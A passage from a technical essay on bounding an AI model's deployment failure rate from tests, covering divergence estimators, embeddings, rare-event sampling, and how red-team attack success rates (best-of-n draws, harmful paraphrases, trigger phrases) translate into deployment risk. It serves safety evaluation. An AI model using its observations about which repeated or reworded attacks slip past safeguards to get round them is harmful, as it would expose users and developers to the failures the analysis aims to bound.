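| 1 (KL) | k/ln k | 72,000 |
| 2 | 2k^(1/2) | 2,000 |
| 5 | 5k^(4/5) | 320,000 |
| 10 | 10k^(9/10) | 2.5 million |
| ∞ | k ln k | 14 million |

Order 2 is easier to estimate than KL here because it depends only on how often two random prompts fall in the same category. A sample of 2,000 prompts contains about 2 million pairs, so even a uniform distribution over a million categories would produce about two matches. Order 5 needs five prompts in the same category, which happens far less often. Infinite order requires finding out whether one category is, say, 50% more common than the rest, when chance will make some categories look more common than they are. Adibi and Krysta show that an earlier figure of k/ln k for this case was wrong because it relied on a method unsuited to a quantity determined by a single category.

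These savings apply to whole-number orders. Fixed fractional orders above 1 need a number of samples nearly proportional to k, so order 2.5 needs far more samples than order 2 or 3 when k is large. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (2026) closes the remaining gaps between the upper and lower bounds for fixed orders, up to constants that depend on the order. The results also assume that Q is known exactly. When the test shares must also be estimated from samples, the categories rarest in testing cause the most trouble.

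### Nearest neighbours

A second method avoids categories by representing each prompt as a point in d-dimensional space. For each of m deployment prompts, one measures the distance a_i to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other deployment prompts and the distance b_i to its k-th nearest neighbour among the n test prompts. Here k is a small fixed number, such as 3. If test prompts are scarce in that region, b_i is larger than a_i. Volume grows as the d-th power of distance, so (b_i/a_i)^d estimates the density ratio after a correction for sample size. Averaging the logarithms gives

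estimate of D(P||Q) = (d/m) × Σ ln(b_i/a_i) + ln(n/(m − 1)).

Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, derive how fast the error falls. If both densities have sharp boundaries and stay above a positive minimum inside them, the bias falls roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the smaller of the two sample sizes. For smooth densities with tails like those of a normal distribution, it falls roughly as N^(−2/(d+2)). Zhao and Lai also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case.

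| Dimensions | Increase in samples to halve the bias, sharp boundaries | Increase in samples to halve the bias, smooth densities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 64 times |
| 768 | about 10^231 times | about 10^116 times |

Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions, commonly 768. Estimation may be easier on real data than in the worst case. In Zhao and Lai's simulations with two normal distributions of different variance, the bias fell faster than the theory predicted in one, two and three dimensions, though only slightly faster in three.

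Their error bounds also assume a limit on the density ratio. Without one, some regions contain many deployment prompts but hardly any test prompts, and the distances to the nearest test prompts become large and unstable. In the simulation where the two normal distributions had different means, which makes the ratio unbounded, the variance fell more slowly than in the other simulations. Exact duplicates in the log can also make the estimate infinite, because a_i is zero for any prompt with at least k copies.

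### Classifiers that estimate density ratios

One can also train a classifier to tell deployment prompts from test prompts. If the training set contains equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a prompt the correct probability c of coming from deployment, the density ratio is

w = c/(1 − c).

A prompt with c = 0.9, for example, is nine times as likely in deployment as in testing. Averaging ln w over logged prompts estimates the KL divergence, and averaging powers of w estimates the Rényi divergences.

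The method works well when the distributions overlap a lot and badly when they are easy to tell apart. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains the failure with two normal distributions of variance 1, centred at m and −m. The true value of ln w is 2mx, so a logistic classifier only has to learn the slope 2m. With m = 5 and 100,000 samples from each distribution, the two samples usually do not overlap. Increasing the slope then always improves the fit, so training pushes it towards infinity instead of 10.

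More data reduces the error only slowly. In an experiment in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), the sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly, even though the classifier had the right mathematical form and the data had only one dimension. The paper proposes creating a chain of intermediate distributions between P and Q, training a classifier on each neighbouring pair and multiplying the estimated ratios. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier in the chain is trained on the intermediate distributions but is then used to score samples from P and Q, where it may be inaccurate. It proposes training a single classifier to distinguish all the distributions at once.

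OpenAI's detector of scheming tests shows how this problem would arise in practice. Any estimate of the density ratio for unflagged records depends on the roughly one test record that the detector missed. A better detector would have missed none, making the estimated ratio infinite.

Some methods have proven error rates if the density ratio is smooth, meaning that similar prompts have similar ratios. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (Holzmann and Meister, 2026) gives a method that achieves the best possible rates under this assumption alone, even when the separate densities are too irregular to estimate. But smoothness is doubtful for attacks, because if one exact wording spreads online, it may become 1,000 times as common while close paraphrases stay as rare as before.

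### Variational neural estimators

The fourth method searches for a function that separates the two samples. For any bounded function f of a prompt, Donsker and Varadhan's inequality gives

D(P||Q) ≥ E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f].

The right side equals the KL divergence when f = ln w, up to a technical limit when ln w is unbounded. In practice, a neural network represents f, and training adjusts it to make the right side as large as possible on the available samples. Birrell, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences*, extend the idea to other orders. With the definition of D_α used here, their formula becomes

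D_α(P||Q) = the maximum over f of { (α/(α − 1)) ln E_P[e^((α−1)f)] − ln E_Q[e^(αf)] }.

The estimate is least reliable where it averages an exponential over test samples. McAllester and Stratos consider a network that gives every deployment sample a value of 50 and every test sample a value of 0. The KL formula then returns 50 nats. But prompts with a value of 50 could make up 1/N of the test distribution and still be absent from a sample of N test prompts at least a quarter of the time. Then E_Q[e^f] is at least e^50/N, and the right side of the inequality is at most ln N. With 100,000 samples, only 11.5 of the 50 nats would be justified. The same calculation gives the same upper limit for Birrell and colleagues' formula.

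McAllester and Stratos also compared several estimators of mutual information on artificial data where the true value was known. Mutual information is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the distribution its two parts would have if they were independent. Each training step used 128 samples, for which ln N is 4.85. When the true value was 106.3 nats, the estimators based on lower bounds gave between 4.85 and 62 nats, even with settings chosen to bring each one closest to the truth. Underestimating the divergence is the dangerous error for a safety argument, because it gives too low a limit on p.

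Their alternative, which gave about 104 nats, fits a probability model to each distribution and subtracts one average log-probability from the other. A developer could do something similar by training one language model on test prompts and another on logged prompts. However, the resulting estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower limit on the true value. When the researchers shuffled pairs of sentences, so that the true value should have been close to zero, the method returned −2.64 bits, although a KL divergence cannot be negative. The models fitted in the artificial test also had the correct form or a simple one close to it, whereas nobody knows the correct form for prompts.

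Birrell and colleagues prove that their estimator approaches the true Rényi divergence as the samples and the network grow, if the distributions meet certain conditions, such as having all their probability within a bounded region. They report good results on examples with up to 5,000 dimensions, and found that some Rényi orders were more stable than KL. But the proof gives no error bound for a particular number of samples, so the developer can't use it to work out how far an estimate from 100,000 prompts may be below the true divergence.

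### Embeddings of text

Nearest-neighbour methods need points in space, and the other methods often work better with them, so developers usually convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent the text's meaning. An embedding is a summary of the text, so by the data-processing inequality, even a perfect estimate of the divergence between embeddings gives only a lower limit on the divergence between texts, which is the quantity the developer needs.

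Embeddings can hide a large change in the failure rate. Suppose a group of prompts with nearly identical embeddings makes up 1% of all prompts in both testing and deployment. One wording in the group always defeats the model's safeguards, and it makes up 0.01% of the group in testing but half of it in deployment. If the embeddings cannot distinguish this wording from the others, they show no shift, even though the rate of failures from this wording rises from one in a million prompts to one in 200.

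An embedding that gave every text a different list of numbers would lose no information in principle, but nearest-neighbour methods and smooth classifiers would still blur the differences between texts because they treat nearby points as almost equivalent. Reducing the number of dimensions makes estimation easier but discards more information. The estimate gets closer to the divergence between the embedded distributions, but that divergence may be further from the true one.

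The divergence between embeddings would be enough to limit p if the probability of failure, given the embedding, were the same in testing and deployment. We could then treat failure as a random process applied to the embedding, and the data-processing inequality would give the usual limits. The rewording results of Angell and colleagues make that condition hard to assume for embeddings that place rewordings close together.

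### Assumptions that restore an upper limit

The divergence is much easier to estimate with a formula for the shape of the distributions. If the developer knows that hostility scores are normal with variance 1 in both settings, and that only the means may differ, by μ, the divergence at order α is αμ²/2. With 100,000 scores from each setting, the standard error of μ is about 0.0045, so the estimate at order 10 is 5 nats with a standard error of about 0.045. Without the formula, the same order needed 5 × 10^21 test samples. The estimate depends on the assumption that scores near 10 follow the same curve as scores below 4.4, which nobody can check without observing scores near 10.

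Assuming a limit on the density ratio also works. The earlier assumption that no ratio exceeds 10 limits p to 0.0003 in the running example. This needs no samples from deployment, because the assumption itself sets an upper limit on the strictest divergence. For prompts, it means that no attack, including one that nobody has invented yet, will be more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test.

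Samples could lower the KL estimate further but would hardly improve this limit. A KL divergence of only 0.0004 nats is enough to raise the failure rate from 0.00003 to 0.0003, so the developer would have to show that the divergence is below this to rule out that rise. With 100,000 samples from each distribution and few categories, the error formula of Bu and colleagues gives a worst-case error of about 0.012 nats, ignoring constants, which is about 30 times as large as the divergence to be ruled out.

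The last route uses a finite list of categories with known minimum shares in the test, which the developer can set by choosing how many prompts from each category to include. If every category makes up at least 0.001 of the test, no category's density ratio can exceed 1,000, whatever the deployment data look like. This limits the max-divergence between the category shares to 6.9 nats and p to 0.03.

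Counting the logged prompts of each kind then improves the limit. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 logged prompts are attacks, and the other kinds also occur at the rates in the earlier table. With 95% confidence for all three shares together, attacks make up at most about 1.07% of deployment, so the largest ratio is at most about 10.7. Combining this with the 95% limit on q gives p ≤ 0.00032 with at least 90% confidence.

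It requires every deployment prompt to belong to one of the listed kinds, which would exclude the spoken prompts of the earlier example. It also requires the model to fail at the same rate in deployment as in the test within each kind. This second condition may be roughly true for routine questions. For attacks, it would require users to keep sending the same mixture of attacks that the testers chose, but people who want a harmful answer have a reason to repeat whichever wording works.

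## Choosing the order when the red-team sample is finite

High-order Rényi divergences give the most weight to the large density ratios that can make a rare failure common in deployment, but the averages they use depend on outcomes that a finite red-team sample may not contain. The order that best balances sensitivity to these ratios against reliable estimation depends on how the distribution shifts between evaluation and deployment.

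### A smooth shift

Consider again the one-unit rise in the mean hostility score, for which the divergence of order α is α/2. With q at the running example's upper limit of 0.00003, the Rényi limit is

p ≤ (0.00003 × e^(α/2))^((α−1)/α).

The table shows this limit and the number of prompts needed to estimate E_Q[w^α], the average from which the divergence is calculated, with a standard error of 30%. The table applies if the developer can calculate the density ratio of any prompt. The estimate can use test prompts or logged prompts from deployment.

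| Order | Limit on p | Test prompts needed | Logged prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0090 | 600 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 90,000 | 600 |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 99 million | 90,000 |
| 4.56 (best) | 0.00175 | 12 billion | 3.6 million |
| 5 | 0.0018 | 800 billion | 99 million |
| 10 | 0.0076 | 3 × 10^44 | 2 × 10^36 |

The highest failure rate this shift could produce is 0.0013, which happens if the model fails on exactly the most hostile 0.003% of test prompts. The best limit is about a third higher, the order-2 limit is seven times as high, and the KL limit is 0.073.

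Stopping at order 3 raises the limit only from 0.00175 to 0.0026, while reducing the number of test prompts needed from 12 billion to 90,000, which the developer has. With 100,000 logged prompts, the developer can also use order 4, whose limit is only 4% above the best one. At order 3, a 30% error in the average changes the limit by only about 10%, because the limit depends on the average raised to the power 1/α.

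Estimating at the best order takes many test samples whenever q is small. By the earlier result of Dupuis and colleagues, the best order is the one at which the reweighted distribution T_α has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the test distribution. The distribution of failing test cases has the same divergence from the test distribution. By the exponential rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the estimate therefore needs about e^(ln(1/q)) = 1/q test samples, or 33,000 here, even to have a chance of being roughly right. A tester would need the same number of trials, on average, to see one failure of probability q.

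A similar result holds for logged prompts. The best limit is e^(−D(T_α||P)), and estimating it takes at least about e^(D(T_α||P)) logged prompts, or about 570, the reciprocal of the limit. A developer with that many logged prompts could instead run the model on them and count the failures. If the model handled all 100,000 logged prompts safely, the rule of three would limit p to 0.00003 for traffic like that in the log, far below anything in the table. The divergence is still useful because one estimate covers every event with the same q, so the developer need not repeat the work for each new definition of failure. It may also be the only option when nobody can rebuild the files and tools that a logged conversation involved.

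Calculating the limit at every order and keeping the lowest is unsafe. However one reweights n test prompts, the result has a KL divergence of at most ln n from the original sample. If n is less than 1/q, this divergence cannot reach ln(1/q), the value that marks the best order, so the estimated limit keeps falling as the order rises, whatever the true shift. With 1,000 test prompts, for example, the highest hostility score is usually about 3.24, where the density ratio is 15.5. The estimated limit at infinite order is then 15.5 × 0.00003, or about 0.00046, although the true failure rate could be 0.0013. Fixing the order before looking at the estimates avoids this error.

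Dupuis and colleagues call the estimation of these averages "the main roadblock", since finding the best order is easy once they are known. For small changes in a parameter, they offer a way round it. Let b be the largest rate at which any outcome's log-probability rises with the parameter, and let v be the variance of that rate over outcomes. Then ln q rises at a rate of at most

b ln(1/q) + √(2v ln(1/q)).

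With b = v = 1 and q = 0.00003, this is about 15. The developer can estimate v from ordinary samples, but has to assume a value for b because it is a maximum.

### A rare region that the log misses

The normal shift is a favourable case because it changes common scores as well as rare ones. Now suppose that deployment differs from testing only in the share of one small region of prompts, perhaps a single attack, which rises from 10^-9 in testing to 10^-4 in deployment.

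The density ratio in the region is 100,000. The KL divergence is only 0.001 nats, because few deployment prompts fall in the region. At order 2, the region contributes 10^-9 × 100,000² = 10 to the average and everything else contributes about 1, so the divergence is ln 11, or 2.4 nats. The max-divergence is ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats.

A log of 1,000 deployment prompts misses the region about 90% of the time. All the observed ratios are then 0.9999, so the estimated order-2 divergence is −0.0001 nats, and its standard error is zero because the ratios do not vary. If the log contains one prompt from the region, the estimate is 4.6 nats. No log of this size can give an estimate close to the true value of 2.4 nats.

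The developer's full log of 100,000 prompts would contain about ten from the region, but these help only if their density ratios are known. Without the ratios, the developer would see only ten similar prompts in the log and none in the test. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.00003 for the region's test share, so the developer could conclude from the samples that the ratio is probably above 3, but not that it is 100,000.

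Missing the region causes more serious errors at higher orders. The true worst case is p = 0.00013, of which 0.0001 comes from the missed region and 0.00003 from failures elsewhere. With an estimated divergence of zero, the order-2 limit is √0.00003 = 0.0055, which still holds because it is so loose. From order 8 upwards, the limit falls below 0.00013 and no longer holds. At infinite order it is 0.00003, less than a quarter of the worst case.

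A low order does not always provide such protection. A log of m prompts can easily miss a region that makes up 3/m of deployment, and the model might fail on every prompt there, so without further assumptions the log cannot support any limit on p below about 3/m, or 0.003 for 1,000 prompts. If q were one in a million and the estimated divergence were zero, the order-2 limit would be 0.001, and a missed region could make it false.

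The limits for this shift are poor even when the divergences are known exactly. The best order is about 1.8, which gives a limit of 0.014. Order 3 gives 0.097, and infinite order gives no useful limit, because 0.00003 × 100,000 is greater than 1. The normal shift favours orders between 3 and 5, so no single order suits both. A developer who knows about the region can get a better limit by treating it separately, like the spoken prompts earlier, and adding its share of 0.0001 to the limit for everything else. The total is 0.00013, about a hundredth of the best Rényi limit.

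### What an attack success rate measures

Red-team samples could help find such regions. A random test of 100,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of including a prompt from the region in the last example, while a skilled attacker might find one in an afternoon. The discovery would show that A is not empty and give the developer an idea of what some of its members look like. The developer could then search the log for similar prompts and test the model on more of them.

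Turning the share of successful attacks into a deployment failure rate is much harder. Importance weighting would multiply each red-team case by its probability in deployment divided by the probability that the red team chose it. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts succeed. If every successful prompt was 1,000 times as likely in the red team's search as in deployment, this 40% success rate corresponds to a deployment failure rate of 0.0004. If every successful prompt was a million times as likely, the same 40% corresponds to 0.0000004.

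Reweighting red-team results to match deployment requires the probability with which each prompt was selected, and searches by hand don't provide it. Searchers also adapt to the model's answers, but adaptation alone does not rule out reweighting. If a program draws each new prompt from known probabilities, it can divide by the probability that applied at that step, and the weighted average is still unbiased if every failing prompt had some chance of selection at every step. But the developer would also need each prompt's probability in deployment, which nobody can calculate for users' prompts.

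Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a well-defined quantity only after testers specify what counts as success, which distribution the attackers' goals come from, and what resources the attackers have. They accept that red teaming can also provide an "existence proof" that a failure is possible without any of these specifications.

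One of their examples compares two attack methods with published success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one. For the second, they drew only one response. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each draw, the probability that at least one of 392 draws is harmful is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The difference between 89% and 31% could therefore come largely from the number of draws.

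Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of drawing repeated responses without any attack. Another group had put 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, and reported a success rate of 31% with one response each. Chouldechova's group drew 50 responses to each request, at a setting that made them highly random, and at least one succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88%. The two groups used different automated judges, so their figures are not exactly comparable. All three figures are also doubtful as measures of safety because many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

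Judge errors matter even more when failures are rare. The expected measured rate is the true failure rate times the share of failures the judge catches, plus the rate of safe responses times the share it wrongly flags. If the true rate is 0.00003 and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses, the measured rate will be about 0.001, and nearly all apparent failures will be false alarms. Correct density ratios would not remove this error.

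### An attacker who keeps the worst of n draws

One kind of attacker is simple enough for an exact limit. Suppose the attacker draws n context–response pairs independently from the evaluation distribution and keeps the worst one. The kept pair can belong to an event B only if at least one of the n draws does, and the probability of that is at most n × Q(B). This holds for every event, so no density ratio exceeds n, and

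p ≤ nq.

The same argument covers any other rule for choosing among the draws. For an attacker who always recognises a failure, the exact rate is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is close to the limit nq when nq is small. With q = 0.00003 and 100 draws, the limit is 0.003 and the exact rate is 0.002996. With 392 draws, the limit is 0.0118. At about 33,000 draws the limit reaches 1 and is no longer useful.

This attacker gives a strong reason to use infinite order. With 100 draws, the KL divergence is ln 100 − 0.99, or 3.6 nats, and the KL limit on p is 41%. The order-2 divergence is 3.9 nats, and its limit is 3.9%. The max-divergence is higher, at 4.6 nats, but its limit is only 0.3%. A developer can also calculate the max-divergence from the number of draws, without any samples. High-order divergences are hard to estimate, but a developer can sometimes derive them from a description of how the shift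 arises.

The limit also covers an attacker who picks one request at random from the test's distribution and repeats it n times, though this attacker may succeed much less often than nq suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues measured success on 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 at different settings for response randomness. The average success rate for a single draw stayed near 20% at all but the highest settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 draws rose with randomness, because more requests had a small chance of success on each draw. When responses vary little, a request tends to either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, so repeating it gains the attacker little.

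The formula's weakest assumption is that the attacker draws prompts from the evaluation distribution. If each prompt is at most ten times as likely to come from the attacker as from the test, the limit becomes 10nq. If the attacker uses prompts that the test could never have produced, the formula gives no limit. An attacker who rewrites each prompt after seeing the last answer will soon leave the test's distribution, so the formula better describes attackers who make many attempts than those who adapt their prompts.

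### Weighting responses to a fixed prompt

Importance weighting works much better when the prompt is fixed and only the response is random. Testers can sample from a second model that fails more often and reweight its responses, because they can compute each response's probability under both models. The ideal second model would produce only the original model's failures, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one sample would be enough to find it. Building that model exactly would require already knowing the failure probability, so testers approximate it.

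Angell and colleagues tested this on five open models and the 313 harmful requests described earlier. They chose the second model's settings using 10% of the requests, then drew 1,000 weighted responses to each request and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Most estimates agreed closely, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It also worked for two milder faults, flattery and invented facts, each tested on 20 harmless but leading questions. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

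The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures. The researchers left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no failure, which would usually exclude requests with a failure probability well below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, too low to check with any feasible number of ordinary responses. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into its estimates.

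In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and compared it with their own technique, which samples only from the original model. Their technique pauses at intervals, copies partly written responses that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to compensate.

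| Type of request | Failure rate from 10,000 ordinary samples | Error of Angell and colleagues' method | Error of Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

These results may be unfair to the older method. In the disinformation test, only 2.34% of its samples were failures, compared with 2.59% under ordinary sampling, so the second model did not make failures more common in the sample. At a failure rate of 2.59%, an estimate from a single run of 1,024 ordinary samples would typically be off by about 19%. The retest therefore shows that the older method can do worse than ordinary sampling when the second model is poorly chosen, but not how well it does with a good one.

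Liu and colleagues also tested their technique on a much rarer failure, a toxic story from a very small model, which had a probability of 0.0000124. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples, estimates from the best versions of the technique averaged within about 4% of this value. But the standard deviation between runs was about 0.00002, which is larger than the probability itself, so a developer who did only one run might get an estimate several times too high or close to zero.

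Their most useful finding for a safety argument comes from changing the definition of failure. They collected samples for one threshold of toxicity and then lowered the threshold, which raised the true failure rate from 0.000044 to 0.00029. Reweighting the old samples with Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.00012, which is 58% too low, while Liu and colleagues' technique stayed within about 14% of the true rate. A second model designed to produce one kind of failure may almost never produce another, so absolute continuity fails, or nearly fails, for the wider event. Red-team samples collected for one policy have the same weakness when the policy changes.

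### Estimating the probability of failing prompts

The probability of a failing prompt is harder to estimate than the probability of a failing response, even when the tester has specified the distribution of prompts exactly. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) examined how often a random input would make a chosen word fragment the most likely output of very small models. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, methods that searched for triggering inputs and reweighted them often found none, and so returned an estimate of exactly zero.

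For a safety limit, a zero of this kind is worse than a clean test, because the rule of three does not apply to a search. Another method, which works with the model's internal activity instead of its inputs, tended to give estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu found that it could beat their own, less biased method when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. A developer who needs an upper limit on p has reason to prefer overestimates to underestimates.

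*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates such probabilities without access to a model's internals. Its method, RareTrap, uses the vocabulary of a small second model to turn random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. It tries up to 1,000 random prompts, keeps the worst 10%, and generates variations at least as bad as the mildest prompt it kept. Each repetition of this step multiplies the probability by 0.1, so three repetitions reach events of around one in 1,000 or rarer.

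The failures in this study were responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeated themselves endlessly. The estimated probability of an overlong response was 0.00034 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning level and 0.013 for GPT-5.4 at its highest level. RareTrap needed 3,700 prompts for the first estimate and 1,900 for the second. For four combinations of model and failure that were common enough to check by ordinary sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs agreed with the sampling result.

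Unlike an attack success rate, each of these figures is a failure rate under a definite distribution, but that distribution is artificial and the results depend heavily on it. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, an open model from Nvidia, the probability of an overlong response was 0.55 with prompts based on its own vocabulary and 0.0093 with prompts based on another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as controlled comparisons and "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A three-word question from a real user has essentially no chance of appearing among prompts of 40 tokens, so the divergence of deployment from this distribution is infinite at every order from 1 upwards.

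### Weighting by category

A developer who cannot calculate the density ratio of each prompt may still know each broad category's share of deployment. The simplest method is to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in each category, multiply it by the category's share of deployment, and add the results. In the running example, the 100,000 clean trials include 98,900 routine prompts, 1,000 long-document prompts and 100 attacks. Their deployment shares are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. If all three bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, the upper bound on the deployment failure rate is 0.00065.

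Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, obtain a lower limit by treating the categories together. They studied systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Engineers test these systems on simulated emergencies, but the mixture of emergencies in a real plant may be different.

Let category i have n_i clean trials, a deployment share of s_i and an unknown failure rate of q_i. The probability that every trial passes is at most e^(−Σ n_i q_i). At 95% confidence, the possible failure rates therefore satisfy Σ n_i q_i ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3. The deployment failure rate is Σ s_i q_i. To make it as large as possible, one puts all the failures in the category where s_i/n_i is largest, because failures there add the most to deployment for each one expected in the test. This gives

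p ≤ 3 × the largest value of s_i/n_i.

In the running example, the largest value is 0.01/100, for attacks, and the limit is 0.0003. This limit is the earlier max-divergence limit applied to category shares, so the developer does not need to choose an order.

The formula also shows where more tests would help. Adding 900 attacks and 4,000 long-document prompts would raise those categories to 1,000 and 5,000 trials. If the model passed them all, the limit on p would fall tenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.00003, with 5% more testing. Adding the same 4,900 trials to the routine category would not change the limit.

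Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean trials in five categories, one of which has only six trials. If the test matches deployment, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.001. If the small category's share rises from 0.002 to 0.102, its density ratio becomes 51 and the formula gives a limit of 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, because the formula overestimates the limit when a category has very few trials. With 300 more trials in the small category, the limit would stay at or below 0.0022 even if any one category's share rose by 0.1, and with 300 more in every category it would stay at 0.001.

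Uncertainty about the shares can require many more trials when there are many categories. Suppose a developer has 1,000 categories, knows only that none will exceed 1% of deployment, and wants to show that p is below 0.0001. Each category needs 300 clean trials, or 300,000 in total. If the shares were known exactly, 30,000 trials would be enough.

Like the earlier limit from category counts, this one assumes that nothing relevant to failure shifts within a category. Angell and colleagues' experiment with 25 paraphrases of each request is strong evidence against that assumption for harmful requests. For one request, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the most harmful paraphrase. A test that contained only the original wording would almost certainly find no harmful responses, but users who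 discovered the paraphrase would get one more than a quarter of the time.

Finer categories reduce the problem but do not remove it, because two wordings with the same meaning will usually fall in the same category. The developer can instead allow for a shift within the category by using the worst-of-n limit. Suppose each attack in deployment is the worst of 100 draws from the attacks in the test. The density ratio within the category is then at most 100, so the developer must multiply the attack category's s_i/n_i by 100. With 1,000 clean attack trials, the limit on p rises from 0.00003 to 0.003. Restoring the original limit would take 100,000 clean attack trials, as many trials as in the whole original test.

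Red-team samples can help the developer choose the categories. If an attacker finds that the model fails on requests hidden in spreadsheets, the developer can make these a separate category and draw new examples by a fixed procedure. The developer can then measure the category's failure rate on the new examples, and may be able to estimate from the log how common the category is in deployment. The failure rate should exclude the attacker's own examples, because the attacker selected them for succeeding.

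## When the deployed model differs from the evaluated one

Sometimes the contexts stay the same after testing but the model changes, for example because the developer compresses it or fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples). The density ratio of a context–response pair is then the response's probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the evaluated model. A developer who can run both models can calculate this ratio exactly, which makes the divergence easier to estimate than when the contexts change.

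A system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions, normally counts as part of the context, so deploying the model with a system prompt that the test never used would make the divergence infinite. The developer can instead count the system prompt as part of the model and compare the same model's responses under the tested and deployed prompts.

The same calculation works for whole conversations, even though different responses lead to different replies from users and so change later contexts. If users and tools react to the same history in the same way under both models, their probabilities cancel, leaving only the ratios of the two models' response probabilities.

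The method for drawing responses also matters. If the testers always took the model's most likely next word and the deployed service draws words at random, most deployment responses had probability zero in testing, so the divergence is infinite.

### Estimating the divergence between two models

When the contexts are the same, the chain rule reduces the KL divergence to the average divergence between the two models' responses. Calculating this exactly would require covering every possible response, so the usual estimate is the average of ln w over responses sampled from the deployed model. This estimate is unbiased (correct on average at any sample size), but a small sample can give a negative number even though the true divergence is never negative.

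Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the random error in estimating KL divergence from sampled responses. At each position in a response, their method uses the probabilities that both models assign to every token in the vocabulary to calculate the exact KL divergence between their next-token distributions. It then adds these divergences together. The estimate is still unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the usual estimate.

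Suppose the deployed model begins its answer to some request with "Sure" once in 10,000 times, and the evaluated model does so once in a billion. The usual estimate reflects this difference only if a sampled response begins with "Sure", and 1,000 samples would probably include none that do. The improved estimate includes the difference, about 0.001 nats, at the first position of every sample.

Amini and colleagues tested the improved method on a version of GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews. The KL divergence between the two models was 6.76 nats per response. With one response to each of 512 prompts, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for the usual method and 0.11 for the improved one, so the improved method needs about half as many samples for the same precision. A popular third method had a standard deviation of 2.54, because it also averages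 the ratio of the original model's probability to the trained model's, which can be enormous for responses that training has made rare.

Even a precise estimate of the KL divergence can give a limit too high to be useful. With q at the running example's upper limit of 0.00003, a divergence of 6.76 nats allows a deployment failure rate of up to 71%. The training changed only the tone of film reviews, but the limit has to hold for any training that produces the same divergence, including training that makes a model dangerous.

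The estimate can also miss a difference that appears only in rare contexts, such as prompts that contain a trigger phrase.

Higher-order Rényi divergences remain hard to estimate, even with exact density ratios. Over a long response, ln w is the sum of many small terms and may be roughly normal. If it is, and the KL divergence is D, the earlier rule for sample sizes gives about e^((α−1)²D) responses from the deployed model at order α. For D = 1, this is about three responses at order 2 and 9 million at order 5. For D = 6.76, estimating even order 3 takes more than 500 billion.

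### How small differences accumulate

A KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. Probability ratios multiply across tokens, so even if no token is ever more than 1.01 times as likely under the deployed model, a 1,000-token response can be 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times as likely. For a q of 0.00003, the max-divergence limit on p is then 0.63. The per-token ratio would have to be at most 1.0023 to keep the ratio for the whole response below 10.

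An intermediate order can give a much tighter limit if the ratio also has a minimum. Suppose each token's ratio lies between 0.99 and 1.01, whatever text came before it. The divergence at one position is largest when half of the probability goes up by 1% and half goes down by 1%. The total divergence is at most the sum of these largest values over all positions, by the rule from Berta and Tomamichel.

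| Order | Largest divergence per token (nats) | Over 1,000 tokens | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.00013 |
| ∞ | 0.00995 | 9.95 | 0.63 |

Order 10 does well because it gives little weight to the extremely unlikely response in which the probability of all 1,000 tokens rose by 1%. But fine-tuning can easily violate the assumption. At 0.00005 nats per token, it would have taken 135,000 tokens for the film-review model's divergence to reach 6.76 nats. Nobody can check the ratios after every possible opening of a response, and a change from refusing to complying may depend mostly on the first few tokens.

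### Whether a small KL divergence keeps a safe model safe

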